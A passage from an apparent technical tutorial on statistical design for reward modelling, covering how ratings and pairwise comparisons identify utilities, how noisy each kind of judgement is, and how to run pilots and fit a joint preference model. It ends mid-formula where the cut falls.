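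The ratio $\beta_1/\beta_0$ is the same for every $c$, so an analyst with both kinds of data can learn that comparisons are, say, twice as precise as ratings. Goldberger and Rudi fix the unit by choosing the prior variance of the utilities, but setting $\beta_1 = 1$ would also work. Setting both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_0$ to 1, however, assumes that the two kinds of judgement are equally precise. That may be false, so the analyst should estimate the ratio instead.

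### Four responses to two prompts

Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, and each response has its own utility. The votes identify $u_A - u_B$ and $u_C - u_D$. Raising both $u_C$ and $u_D$ by 100 changes neither difference, so the votes don't show whether A is better than C. There are four unknowns, but the number of independent rows, called the rank, is only two. The number of unknowns minus the rank, also two here, is the number of independent ways to change the parameters without changing any prediction.

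Now suppose annotators also rate A and C. The unknown neutral level $t$ adds a fifth column:

| Judgement | $u_A$ | $u_B$ | $u_C$ | $u_D$ | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compared with B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C compared with D | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rating of A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Rating of C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

No row is a combination of the others, so the rank is 4 for 5 unknowns. The only change the data cannot detect is adding the same number to all five unknowns. This is harmless because it preserves the gaps between responses and between each response and the neutral level. Nobody compared A with C, but subtracting C's rating row from A's gives $u_A - u_C$.

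This works only if $t$ is the same for both prompts, but people may expect more from a factual answer than from a poem about a goldfish. If each prompt has its own neutral level, there are six unknowns, the rank is still 4, and the two prompts are unconnected again. The same happens if one annotator rates A, another rates C, and each has a personal offset. To connect the prompts, the annotators would have to rate at least one response in common.

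### Why some responses need both kinds of judgement

The rating rows above also assume that the analyst knows how much a rating changes per unit of utility. For a slider this is the gain $a$, and for a thumbs-up it is $\beta_0$ once $\beta_1$ is fixed. If the gain is unknown, the same four judgements are not enough.

Suppose the votes put A 1.69 units above B, and the average slider scores are 75 for A and 60 for C. The gap between A and C is $15/a$, where $a$ is the gain. If the gain is 15, the gap is 1 and C is 0.69 above B. If the gain is 5, the gap is 3 and C is 1.31 below B. Both gains are consistent with the same scores and votes, so these data can't determine whether B or C is better.

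Rating B as well would identify the gain. If B averages 50, then 25 slider points correspond to 1.69 units of utility, and the gain is about 15. Rating D instead would also work. When the comparisons form isolated pairs, as they usually do for chatbots, someone must therefore rate both responses in at least one compared pair. With longer chains of comparisons, people can rate any two responses in the same chain. In practice, a single pair gives a poor estimate of the gain, so the design needs an overlap set, a group of responses that people both rate and compare. The two responses in each pair should differ in quality, because if they are equally good, the score difference and the utility gap are both 0. They should not differ so much that the votes are unanimous.

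The problem also arises between groups of ratings. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk describe an image-quality study that held seven rating sessions, one for each type of distortion, and ended up with a different scale for each. To put the ratings on one scale, the researchers ran eight more experiments in which people rated some of the images again, and used the new scores to rescale the old ones linearly. A linear rescaling has two unknowns, a gain and an offset.

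Shared features can sometimes replace an overlap set. If comparisons identify the weight on length, and ratings of entirely different responses identify $a$ times that weight, dividing the second by the first gives the gain, $a$. But this relies on length mattering equally in both sets of responses. If it doesn't, the analyst will wrongly attribute the difference to the gain.

### Whatever depends only on the prompt cancels

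We can add a third feature to the presidential example, equal to 1 if the prompt asks for a fact. Its value is 1 for both answers, so $x_A = (1, 3.3, 1)$ and $x_B = (0, 0.2, 1)$, and the comparison has the row $(1, 3.1, 0)$. The weight on the third feature multiplies zero in this row and in every other comparison between answers to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that comparisons identify only those directions of the weight vector that change the difference between two rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly proves that, for any reward function, adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged.

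Features that combine prompt and response do not cancel. The feature "the prompt asks for a fact and the answer gets it right" equals 1 for A and 0 for B, so comparisons can show that accuracy matters more for some prompts than for others.

Features also let us apply what we learn from comparisons within prompts to other prompts. If utility depends only on accuracy and length, and the comparisons identify both weights, we can calculate the utility gap between A and C from their features without any ratings. This assumes that utility has no prompt-only term, which we can't test with comparisons within prompts.

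### Connected comparisons

When every response has its own utility, a graph shows which utility differences the comparisons can identify. Each response is a point, and a line joins two points if someone compared them. If the graph is connected, meaning a path links every pair of points, the comparisons identify all the differences. Otherwise, a separate constant can be added to the utilities in each piece without changing the difference between any compared responses, and the comparisons among $n$ responses in $k$ pieces have rank $n - k$. Fang and colleagues accordingly describe connectedness as necessary for a global ranking.

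Reward-model data are about as disconnected as possible. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that $N$ responses typically come with only $N/2$ comparisons, so each pair is a separate piece. A dataset with 40,000 such pairs leaves 40,000 free shifts, one per pair. Data from sites that rank whole models are much better connected, because the points are models, which are compared with one another on many prompts. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 models and over 1.7 million comparisons, in which each model took part in more than 26,000 on average.

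A rating adds a line from the response to one extra point, the neutral level, which is why a rating of A and a rating of C were enough to connect the two prompts. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) uses a similar method for light fields, which are images that also record the direction of the light. Viewers scored each processed version by how far it fell short of the original, then compared only the versions whose scores left the order unclear. The analysis turned the scores into comparisons and included the original as an extra point, which gave each scene's scale a fixed reference.

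A connected graph can still give poor estimates if the connections are weak. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, bound the error using the graph's Laplacian, which is the average of $zz^\top$ over all comparison rows $z$. If the Laplacian's smallest non-zero eigenvalue is small, the bound is large. For example, suppose there are 100 responses and a fixed number of equally informative comparisons. If each response is compared only with its neighbours in a chain, the total squared error is about 34 times as large as when the comparisons are spread over all possible pairs, because errors add up along the chain. Comparing every response with one shared reference gives only about twice the error of using all pairs, and uses 99 different pairs instead of 4,950.

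### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators could connect the prompts directly by comparing A with C. Sun and colleagues tested this with three open language models and a fine-tuned version of each, on prompts from Anthropic's datasets about helpful and harmless answers. One set of 40,000 comparisons paired answers to the same prompt, and another paired answers at random across prompts. They trained reward models on each set, used them to pick the best of 500 new answers, and scored the picks with a separate "golden" reward model. The reward models trained across prompts picked higher-scoring answers.

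Picking the best answer to one prompt does not depend on the prompt's level, so knowing the level can't explain the gain. Two further experiments suggest that comparisons across prompts help most when the answers to each prompt are close in quality. When the two answers to a prompt came from the middle of a quality ranking of ten, comparisons within prompts often produced reward models that were of little use, and comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. When the answers were the best and worst of the ten, comparisons across prompts helped much less. Randomly chosen answers to the same prompt differed in quality about as little as the middle-ranked ones.

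*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the longer version of the paper, proves that the utility gap between two answers is larger on average when they answer different prompts than when they answer the same one, because prompts also differ in their average utility. Suppose the utilities of answers to each prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the prompts' average utilities also have a standard deviation of 1. The typical gap is then 1.13 within a prompt and 1.60 across prompts.

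Larger gaps can provide more information about a reward model's weights, even though an answer that is easier to predict has lower Fisher information about the gap itself. A comparison contributes $I\,zz^\top$ to the information about the weights, which is tiny when the two responses are nearly identical because $z$ is then close to zero. With a single feature of weight 1 and a logistic curve, a gap of 0.2 contributes 0.01 and a gap of 2 contributes 0.42. Beyond a gap of about 2.4, the contribution falls again because the outcome becomes too predictable.

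The main weakness of these experiments is that golden reward models, not people, supplied the labels, with random errors that became rarer as the gap between the two answers' scores grew. Such a model scores every answer on one scale, so it can compare a poem with a fact about South Africa as easily as it can compare two poems. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a later paper on choosing which answers to label, argues that the method works if people judge by one number that is comparable across prompts. It also considers that this number may change so abruptly from prompt to prompt that learning about one prompt helps little with another. A person choosing between the poem and the fact may well judge which prompt is more worthwhile, or how good each answer is for its kind, and these are different utilities. Research on image and video quality has a similar problem. *Improving Maximum Likelihood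 Difference Scaling method to measure inter content scale* (Pastor, Krasula and colleagues, 2022) points out that quality scales built from different source material are generally not comparable, and extends the scaling method to make them so.

### When the missing level matters

The level doesn't affect which answer to a prompt scores highest, because adding a constant to all the scores keeps them in the same order. In principle, it doesn't affect which policy is best in reinforcement learning either, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes the training objective by the same amount whatever the language model answers.

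A threshold for release or refusal does need a level. A system that returns the highest-scoring of $N$ answers will return something even if all $N$ are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject all the answers they see. If $R_i$ is the utility of answer $i$ minus the utility of rejecting everything, then

$$P(i \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

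where the 1 stands for rejection. With two answers at 1 and 0, annotators choose them 58% and 21% of the time and reject both 21% of the time. If both utilities fall by 3, the shares are 11%, 4% and 84%. The odds between the two answers are the same in both cases, so ordinary comparisons could not tell the cases apart, but the rejections can. In a test involving the sentiment of film reviews, withholding answers below a calibrated threshold reduced the number of unacceptable answers that got through by 70%.

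Rho and Lee allow the standard for rejection to vary from prompt to prompt. A positive $R$ therefore means "good enough for this prompt", and the values for A and C do not show which is better overall. They also warn against rebalancing the data so that rejections are as common as other choices. If annotators choose each of two answers 45% of the time and reject both 10% of the time, Rho and Lee's formula implies that resampling the three outcomes to equal shares lowers every estimated $R$ by 1.5. Many acceptable answers would then fall below zero. Rho and Lee note that HelpSteer2-Preference excluded such rejections from training.

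Pooling answers across prompts also requires a level, for example when a developer keeps the best 30% of a large collection as training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this on HelpSteer, the 2023 predecessor of HelpSteer2. HelpSteer has four responses to most prompts, each rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. When a reward model learns from ratings by least squares, the error for a prompt splits into two parts. One concerns the differences between its responses, and the other is the squared gap between the average reward and the average rating. The researchers trained one set of models with both parts, another with the average ratings shuffled among prompts, and a third without the part for averages.

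The 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on correct averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than models trained without averages did, and 0.111 points higher than models trained on shuffled averages did. The models trained without averages ordered responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so a developer using the usual accuracy test would have chosen the models that were worse at selecting responses.

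The level can be informative even in a model trained only on comparisons. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also took six published reward models, three of them trained only on comparisons, and subtracted from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest drop for a model trained on comparisons. Comparisons within prompts do not determine the level, but a network that uses the same weights for all prompts still produces one. The practical benefit is less certain, since models fine-tuned on the responses selected with and without the subtraction did equally well in a preliminary test.

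A developer can't assume that such a level will stay the same. A threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer data kept 26% to 35% in the other half. For five of the six models, it kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2. Some of that difference may be real, because the two datasets have different responses, raters and rating procedures.

### Checks before collecting data

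1. List every unknown, including offsets, gains and precision parameters. Decide whether offsets can differ between annotators or prompts.
2. Fix one zero and one unit. Record any further restriction as an assumption that could be wrong.
3. Write one row for each planned judgement and compute the rank. With an unknown gain the model is no longer linear, so use the derivatives of the expected answers at plausible parameter values. Look at every direction that stays free, and accept only a common shift.
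4. Draw the graph of comparisons, with the neutral level as an extra point if people will also give ratings. Count the pieces, and look for long chains or places where a single judgement holds two large groups together.
5. Have people rate both members of a good number of compared pairs, chosen so that one response is better but some annotators will still prefer the other.
6. Give each annotator several prompts to rate, and make sure that annotators share some responses.
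7. Decide what the utilities are for. A release threshold calls for ratings or a "reject both" option, and pooling calls for ratings that are comparable across prompts. If the only task is to choose among answers to one prompt, comparisons within prompts are enough.
8. Simulate answers from made-up utilities and fit the model from several starting points. If equally good fits disagree about something the project needs to know, change the design.

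## Measuring how noisy each kind of judgement is

A good design makes it possible to estimate the noise levels, but the analyst still has to measure them. In a joint fit, the ratio between the two noise levels determines how much weight each kind of judgement gets. If ratings are noisier than the analyst assumes, their errors will influence the estimated preference vector too much.

### Where the errors come from

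Suppose an annotator gives poem C three stars. Her score depends partly on things other than the poem's quality. She may be strict by habit (her annotator offset). Her cut-points may drift, so that she would have given the same poem four stars that morning. The responses she has just read also affect her score. *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) points out that an image rated 4 out of 5 in one experiment could get a 2 in another, because the experiments differ in training or in the range of distortions. She may also be unsure about the poem itself and judge it differently on a second reading.

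In units of utility, annotator $k$'s rating of response $i$ is

$$r_{ik} = u_i + \delta_k + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

where $\delta_k$ is the annotator's offset and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the residual, which covers everything else. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the residuals 0.8. A single rating then has an error variance of $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$.

If different annotators rate C and D, the difference between their ratings has a variance of 2.0. If one annotator rates both, her offset cancels and the variance falls to $0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28$. When C is one unit better than D, C gets the higher score 76% of the time with different annotators and 81% with the same annotator.

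A direct comparison has no offset either, and no cut-points that could drift. But the annotator can still misjudge both responses. Thurstone's most general formula for the variance of the perceived difference is

$$\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. Case V assumes that $\rho$ is zero, which gives 1.28 again. However, a reader who misunderstands the prompt may misjudge both answers in the same direction. With $\rho = 0.5$ the variance is 0.64, and C wins 89% of the time.

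| Source of error | Ratings by two annotators, subtracted | Ratings by one annotator, subtracted | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator offset | Counts twice | Cancels | Absent |
| Drifting cut-points | Remains | Cancels only if the ratings are close in time | Absent |
| Responses seen recently | Remains | Cancels only if the context is the same | Mostly cancels |
| Uncertainty about the responses | Counts twice | Counts twice | Counts twice, minus any shared error |

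Comparisons also have their own errors, such as a tendency to choose whichever response appears first. Showing the responses in random order turns that bias into noise.

Averaging repeated ratings from one annotator reduces the residual but not the offset. The average of ten ratings of the same response has an error variance of 0.10 if they come from ten annotators, but 0.42 if they come from one, even if her residuals are independent, because all ten share her offset. Some disagreement also reflects real differences in preference rather than noise. If one reader loves rhyme and another hates it, more ratings from each will only confirm that they differ.

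### Seven experiments on Mechanical Turk

We can't tell from the arithmetic whether people's comparisons are less noisy than their ratings. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven experiments, each with 100 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned each worker either to give a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and choose the one they judged to have the larger number.

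The workers rated ten taglines for a product, estimated what share of a box each of 25 circles filled, and counted spelling mistakes in eight paragraphs. They also estimated the ages of ten people from photographs, the distances between 16 pairs of American cities, and the frequencies of ten piano notes. In the last experiment, they rated how relevant 20 images were to the search query "Internet". Each task paid 20 cents.

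To compare the two versions, the researchers turned the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers. Taglines and search results had none, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with one another.

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, sorted ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
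|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had the lower error in all seven tasks. For taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's prose, the difference was two percentage points, which is too small to rely on with about 50 people per version.

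These results make sense because people who compare two things don't first score each one and then check which score is higher. A worker can see which of two circles is larger by looking from one to the other, but to give two percentages he has to estimate each area separately, and both estimates can be wrong. Scores that have already been collected contain more information than the ranking derived from them, but that doesn't mean it's better to ask for scores than for comparisons.

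Annotator offsets can't explain the gap either. Both numbers in each sorted pair came from the same worker, so the offset cancelled. The extra errors must arise within each worker's own judgements, for instance from rounding, drift or not knowing how far a hundred miles is.

The times are harder to interpret because they are medians for a whole task, and Shah and colleagues don't state how many pairs each worker judged. If the ten photographs formed five pairs, a comparison took nearly as long as a rating (6.2 seconds against 7.0). If the taglines also formed five pairs, a comparison took 50 seconds and a rating 34. The spelling, distance and piano comparisons formed connected graphs, so across all workers they covered at least 7, 15 and 9 pairs. If every worker saw all of those pairs, comparisons were faster than ratings in these three tasks. The paper doesn't report whether every worker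 did, so the times are not evidence that one comparison is quicker than one rating.

Fewer errors per answer also don't guarantee better estimates, because a rating can carry more information than a comparison. For the three tasks with connected graphs, the researchers repeatedly drew five workers from each version and estimated the true values by maximum likelihood. They rescaled all values to run from −1 to 1. For city distances, the mean squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with ratings. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with ratings. For spelling, where the two error rates were close, ratings did trivially better, with 0.350 against 0.358. Shah and colleagues later proved that the errors of both formats shrink at the same rate as data accumulate, up to constant factors, so the noise per answer is the main thing to measure.

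### A ratio for the two noise levels

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues estimate the ratio directly, by fitting ratings and comparisons together. For comparisons they use Thurstone's Case V, with the noise $\sigma$ per image fixed at 1.048 to set the unit. For ratings they assume a straight line with normal errors. Let $h$ be the number of units of utility per rating point (one divided by the gain), and let $c$ be the noise of a rating relative to the noise of one image's impression in a comparison. The density of a rating is then

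$$f(r_{ik}) = \frac{h}{c\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(h\,r_{ik}+b-u_i)^2}{2c^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The researchers estimate $h$, $b$, $c$ and the utilities together from the joint likelihood of the ratings and votes, with a weak prior on the utilities to help the fit converge. When $c = 1$, the two formats are equally noisy. When $c = 2$, the noise in ratings has twice the standard deviation of the noise in votes.

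The paper prints a different formula, which gives the rating noise on the common scale as $h\,c\,\sigma$, although its text treats $c$ alone as the ratio. The text is probably right. In the photograph data below, ten rating points correspond to about one unit of utility. Under the printed formula, a value of 1.24 for $c$ would mean that individual ratings scatter by 1.3 points out of 100, which is too little to be credible. If $c$ is the ratio on the common scale, the scatter is a more believable 13 points or so. The printed density also omits the leading factor $h$, so anyone who uses it can raise the likelihood without limit by shrinking $h$ towards zero.

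The researchers report these values:

| Data | What people judged | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| HDR video | 60 compressed videos | 1.5 |
| TID2013 | Distorted photographs | 1.24 |
| LIVE | Distorted photographs | 0.8 |
| Mechanical Turk | Piano notes | 1.74 |
| Mechanical Turk | City distances | 0.91 |
| Mechanical Turk | Spelling mistakes | 0.81 |
| Mechanical Turk | Ages | 0.76 |

TID2013 and LIVE contain the same kind of material, but ratings were noisier than comparisons in one dataset and less noisy in the other. A developer therefore can't reuse the ratio of rating noise to comparison noise from a similar project.

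The last four rows, which come from the experiments of Shah and colleagues, are weak evidence about individual judgements. They are hard to reconcile with the error rates above. For city distances, sorting one worker's numbers gave almost random results, but a $c$ of 0.91 implies that ratings were slightly less noisy than comparisons. Ratings also gave the smaller error for distances when all the workers' answers were used, whereas comparisons did with five workers. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues say that $c$ also reflects the number of measurements here, but the noise level of a single answer shouldn't depend on that number.

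Rater offsets can affect every value in the table. The fitted model has no separate offset for each rater, so $c$ includes these offsets unless they are removed beforehand. In the earlier example, a rating has a total standard deviation of 1.0 and a residual standard deviation of 0.8. If comparisons also have a noise of 0.8 per response, the ratio is 1.25, even though annotators judge each response equally well in both formats. A value like 1.24 could therefore mean that comparisons are easier, or only that some raters are stricter than others. In the second case, estimating the offsets would remove much of the disadvantage of ratings.

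#### Are ratings linear in utility?

The joint model requires a linear relationship between ratings and utility. To test this, the researchers estimated utilities from comparisons alone and plotted them against average ratings, expressed as the loss of quality from the undistorted original. The correlation was 0.977 for the videos. For TID2013, they ran a new experiment in which 22 people rated 175 images from 0 to 100, and the correlation had an absolute value of 0.903. A few of the worst images scored much lower in the comparisons than in the ratings.

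The researchers found too little evidence to justify a curve. But the high correlation between the two measures is weak evidence for a straight line, because it can't rule out a gentle curve. The exceptions lay at the end of the scale, where ratings saturate. The researchers also cite an earlier study by Watson that found a slight curve for compressed video. A stronger test would fit a straight line and an ordered-category model to the same ratings and check which better predicts the comparison votes.

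They also tested whether the noise is the same for every pair. Comparing distorted versions of two different photographs seems harder than comparing two distorted versions of the same one. Ten people judged ten groups of images, and the estimated noise did not differ significantly between the two kinds of comparison. With so little data, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

#### What the ratio is good for

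For TID2013, a rating took 7.7 seconds on average and a comparison took 3.4 seconds. These are times per answer, unlike the Mechanical Turk times. Comparisons may not be faster for chatbots, because people can see a photograph at a glance but take twice as long to read two essays as one.

In simulations with 30 images and these times, the less noisy format gave better estimates for the same total time, and a mixture usually fell between the two. With real data, a mixture sometimes did better than either format alone. For city distances, the error was 0.258 with ratings, 0.304 with comparisons and 0.189 with both. For spelling mistakes, comparisons did badly, and adding them to the ratings raised the error from 0.785 to 0.892.

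Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues recommend running a pilot study, then collecting ratings if $c$ is below 1 and comparisons if it is above 1. This rule of thumb is reasonable for images, but it doesn't account for the cost of each answer or the difference between a numerical rating and a yes-or-no choice.

### Ratings from people with unknown scales

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that a person's scores can hold useful information beyond their order, although many researchers conclude from these errors that only the order is worth keeping. They let each rater convert true quality into a score by any increasing function. For example, one rater might give only high scores, and another might stretch tiny differences across half the scale.

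Suppose two raters each score a different one of two poems, assigned at random. Neither rater has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings can only pick the better poem at random and is right half the time. Choosing the poem with the higher score may be no more accurate, because if one rater always gives higher scores than the other, that rater's poem is always chosen, whichever poem it is.

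The method of Wang and Shah chooses the poem with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1 - y_2|)}{2}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores and $w$ is any function that rises with the difference but stays below 1, such as $w(x) = x/(1+x)$. For example, let the poems have true qualities of 0.8 and 0.3. The first rater reports the true quality and the second adds 1.

- If the first rater gets the better poem, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3. The better poem is behind by 0.5, and the method picks it 33% of the time.
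- If the second rater gets the better poem, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3. It is ahead by 1.5, and the method picks it 80% of the time.

The method is right 57% of the time on average, and it always does better than guessing. Call the better poem's score minus the worse poem's its lead. The leads under the two assignments add up to the first rater's score difference for the two poems plus the second rater's, and both differences are positive because both functions are increasing. So if the better poem is behind under one assignment, it must be ahead by more under the other. Since $w$ gives larger leads more weight, the method is right more often than wrong.

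Wang and Shah also prove that no deterministic method beats guessing in every such case. Even with many raters per item, comparing mean or median scores isn't guaranteed to beat guessing. They extend their method to raters who each score two items, and show that the extended method beats every method based on rankings alone when all true orders are equally likely.

Despite its guarantee, the random method can be much less accurate than choosing the higher score when the raters are well calibrated. In a simulation with two accurate raters, always choosing the higher score made no errors, while the random method made only about a quarter fewer errors than guessing. When one rater was biased, the random method made 9% fewer errors than guessing.

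Wang and Shah's result is compatible with the Mechanical Turk experiments because they assume that a person's scores put items in the same order as that person's ranking would. They explicitly exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where this often fails, and have careful work such as peer review in mind. Their result shows that ratings from different people still contain some information about which response is better, even if nobody knows the raters' scales.

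Developers usually know more than that, because most annotators judge many responses and their offsets can be estimated. But a correction based on few ratings can add more error than it removes. John Langford, a programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, reported that normalising reviewers' scores generally made things significantly worse. The earlier numbers can produce this result. Suppose we estimate an annotator's offset from her average score for three responses whose unknown utilities have a standard deviation of 1. The estimate has an error variance of $(1 + 0.64)/3 = 0.55$, more than the 0.36 the correction is meant to remove. At least five ratings are needed for the full correction to reduce the error. With fewer, it is better to subtract only part of the estimated offset.

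### What a wrong noise level costs

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a learner assumes the wrong amount of noise in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They used demonstrations of a task, comparisons of two attempts, and decisions about when to stop a robot, but not ratings. In each case, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the option's reward. The rationality level $\beta$ is high when people rarely make mistakes. For a comparison, this is the logistic model with noise scale $1/\beta$.

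Many earlier systems set $\beta$ to 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues estimated it from a calibration phase, in which people gave feedback for rewards the researchers had told them. In simulated grid worlds, where an agent moves between coloured squares, using the estimated $\beta$ worked almost as well as using the true one. Setting $\beta$ to 1 did much worse when people made many mistakes, but little harm when they were more reliable than that value implies.

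The researchers advise anyone who can't measure $\beta$ to guess low, because a high $\beta$ makes a mistaken vote count too heavily against the true utilities. Suppose an annotator chooses a response that is two units worse than the other. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives this choice a probability of 12%, so the mistake is only mild evidence against them. With $\beta = 3$, the probability is 0.25%, and the same mistake counts nearly fifty times as heavily.

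The advice to guess a low $\beta$, which means assuming more noise, needs care when two formats share one preference vector, because the weights depend on the ratio of their noise levels. If two independent estimates of the same utility gap have variances of 1 (from ratings) and 0.25 (from comparisons), the right weights give a combined variance of 0.20. Assuming half the true noise standard deviation for ratings raises it to 0.31, while assuming twice the true value raises it only to 0.22, so overestimating the noise is safer here. But assuming twice the true standard deviation for comparisons also raises the combined variance to 0.31, because it again gives ratings too much weight. The larger increases come from giving the noisier format too much weight, which is the effect of guessing a low $\beta$ for the less noisy one.

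Fitting $\beta$ also improved the estimates when simulated people systematically cared too much about the near future or the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. The evidence from real people comes from only seven users, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, using controls designed to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the system also chose which kind of feedback to request.

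### Running a pilot

The noise ratios above come from pictures, sounds and quiz questions, and they vary too much to apply to chatbot answers. The Infinity-Chat data could yield a ratio for open-ended requests if enough responses have both scores and votes. A developer with different prompts or annotators still needs a pilot study to measure their own ratio.

A modest study might use 50 prompts with two responses each and 20 annotators. Each response gets five ratings and each pair gets ten votes, for a total of 500 ratings and 500 votes. The same annotators should do both tasks in separate sessions, half of them starting with ratings and half with comparisons. They should rate each response without seeing the other, because otherwise the ratings are partly comparisons, as in HelpSteer2.

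About a week later, the annotators judge some of the same items again, in a new order and with left and right swapped. On the utility scale of the earlier example, the mean squared difference between two ratings of a response by the same person would be 1.28, twice the residual variance of 0.64. For ratings by two different people it would be 2.0, twice the total variance of 1.0. The difference between the two variances, 0.36, is the variance of the offsets plus any variance from lasting differences in taste about particular responses. The analyst can separate these by checking whether an annotator is strict with everything or only with some answers. Annotators who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are.

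Repeating a few anchor responses in every session reveals whether annotators' ratings drift over time. Showing the same anchor to some annotators after ten strong answers and to others after ten weak ones measures how recent responses affect ratings.

The overlap set then lets us compare the noise of the two formats without knowing the true utilities. Suppose the average ratings of two responses differ by 12 slider points, and 80% of voters choose the higher-rated one. Under the probit curve, 80% corresponds to a gap of 0.84 noise units, so a comparison has a noise of $12/0.84 = 14.3$ slider points. If single ratings scatter by 12 points, the difference between two of them scatters by 17. The ratio of rating noise to comparison noise is then $17/14.3$, or about 1.2.

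Repeating this calculation for every pair and averaging the results would give a biased estimate, because the average ratings contain errors too. Suppose the true gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points and each response has five ratings. Fitting the votes to the observed rating gaps as if they were exact would then make comparisons seem about 70% noisier than they are. The joint likelihood avoids this bias by estimating the utilities together with the noise levels. It should include an offset for each annotator.

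The ratio also needs an interval. One way to get it is to resample annotators and prompts from the pilot with replacement, refit the model, repeat this many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios. Resampling individual answers instead would make the interval too narrow, because all the ratings from one annotator share an offset.

Suppose the analyst knew every gap exactly, and every pair were far enough apart for 84% of voters to agree. With 100 ratings and 100 votes, an estimated ratio of 1.2 would have an interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.7, which includes 1, so the pilot couldn't show which format is noisier. With 500 of each, the interval would be about 1.04 to 1.4. Real intervals will be wider, because the gaps are unknown and the answers aren't fully independent.

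### When every answer is a yes or a no

With thumbs-up ratings, there is no scatter of scores to measure. Goldberger and Rudi propose to calibrate their probit model from three quantities, after fixing the variance $s$ of the utilities. The first is the probability that a comparison of two randomly chosen items agrees with their true order, which determines the precision parameter $\beta_1$ of comparisons. Let $q$ be the share of the variance in perceived gaps that comes from real differences in utility:

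$$q = \frac{2s\beta_1^2}{1+2s\beta_1^2}$$

The probability of matching the true order is then $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\sqrt{q})/\pi$.

The second is the probability that a rating is correct, meaning that an item gets a thumbs-up if its utility is above the threshold $\theta_0$ and a thumbs-down otherwise. The third is the share of all ratings that are thumbs-up. The second and third together determine $\beta_0$ and $\theta_0$.

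Only the third can be calculated directly from the data. The first two require the true utilities, which the project is trying to learn. An expert's ranking can't replace them, because it is also a noisy judgement and may reflect different preferences.

Agreement between annotators can provide an estimate of $q$. If two people compare the same random pair and their errors are independent, then under the same model they agree with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(q)/\pi$. If annotators agree on two thirds of the pairs, $q$ is 0.5. With $s = 1$, this gives $\beta_1 = 0.71$, and a single annotator matches the true order 75% of the time.

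The same approach works for ratings. Suppose half of all ratings are thumbs-up and two raters agree about a response 60% of the time. Then $\beta_0$ is 0.67, almost the same precision as for comparisons, even though raters agree on 67% of comparisons. Two random responses differ from each other more than one response typically differs from an average threshold, so comparisons produce more agreement at equal precision. Raw agreement rates therefore don't show which format is noisier.

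Two assumptions can fail with chatbot data. Answers to the same prompt are usually closer in quality than two random answers, so $2s$ must be replaced by the variance of the quality gaps annotators see. Annotators' errors also may not be independent. If a confident falsehood fools both annotators, they agree, and the formula overestimates their accuracy. Pairs with a planted factual error can expose shared mistakes, but only for prompts that have a right answer.

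## Fitting one preference vector to both kinds of data

Given a likelihood and a noise level for each format, an analyst can look for the preference vector that makes all the ratings and votes together most probable. This is routine when the noise levels are known, but harder when the analyst has to estimate them from the same data or when answers depend on one another.

### The joint log-likelihood

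Take slider ratings in units of utility, with normal errors and a noise level of $\tau$, and votes that follow the logistic curve with unit scale. Each judgement $n$ has its design row $z_n$, as before. The neutral level is the last entry of $w$, so the row ends in −1 for a rating and in 0 for a vote. The function to maximise is

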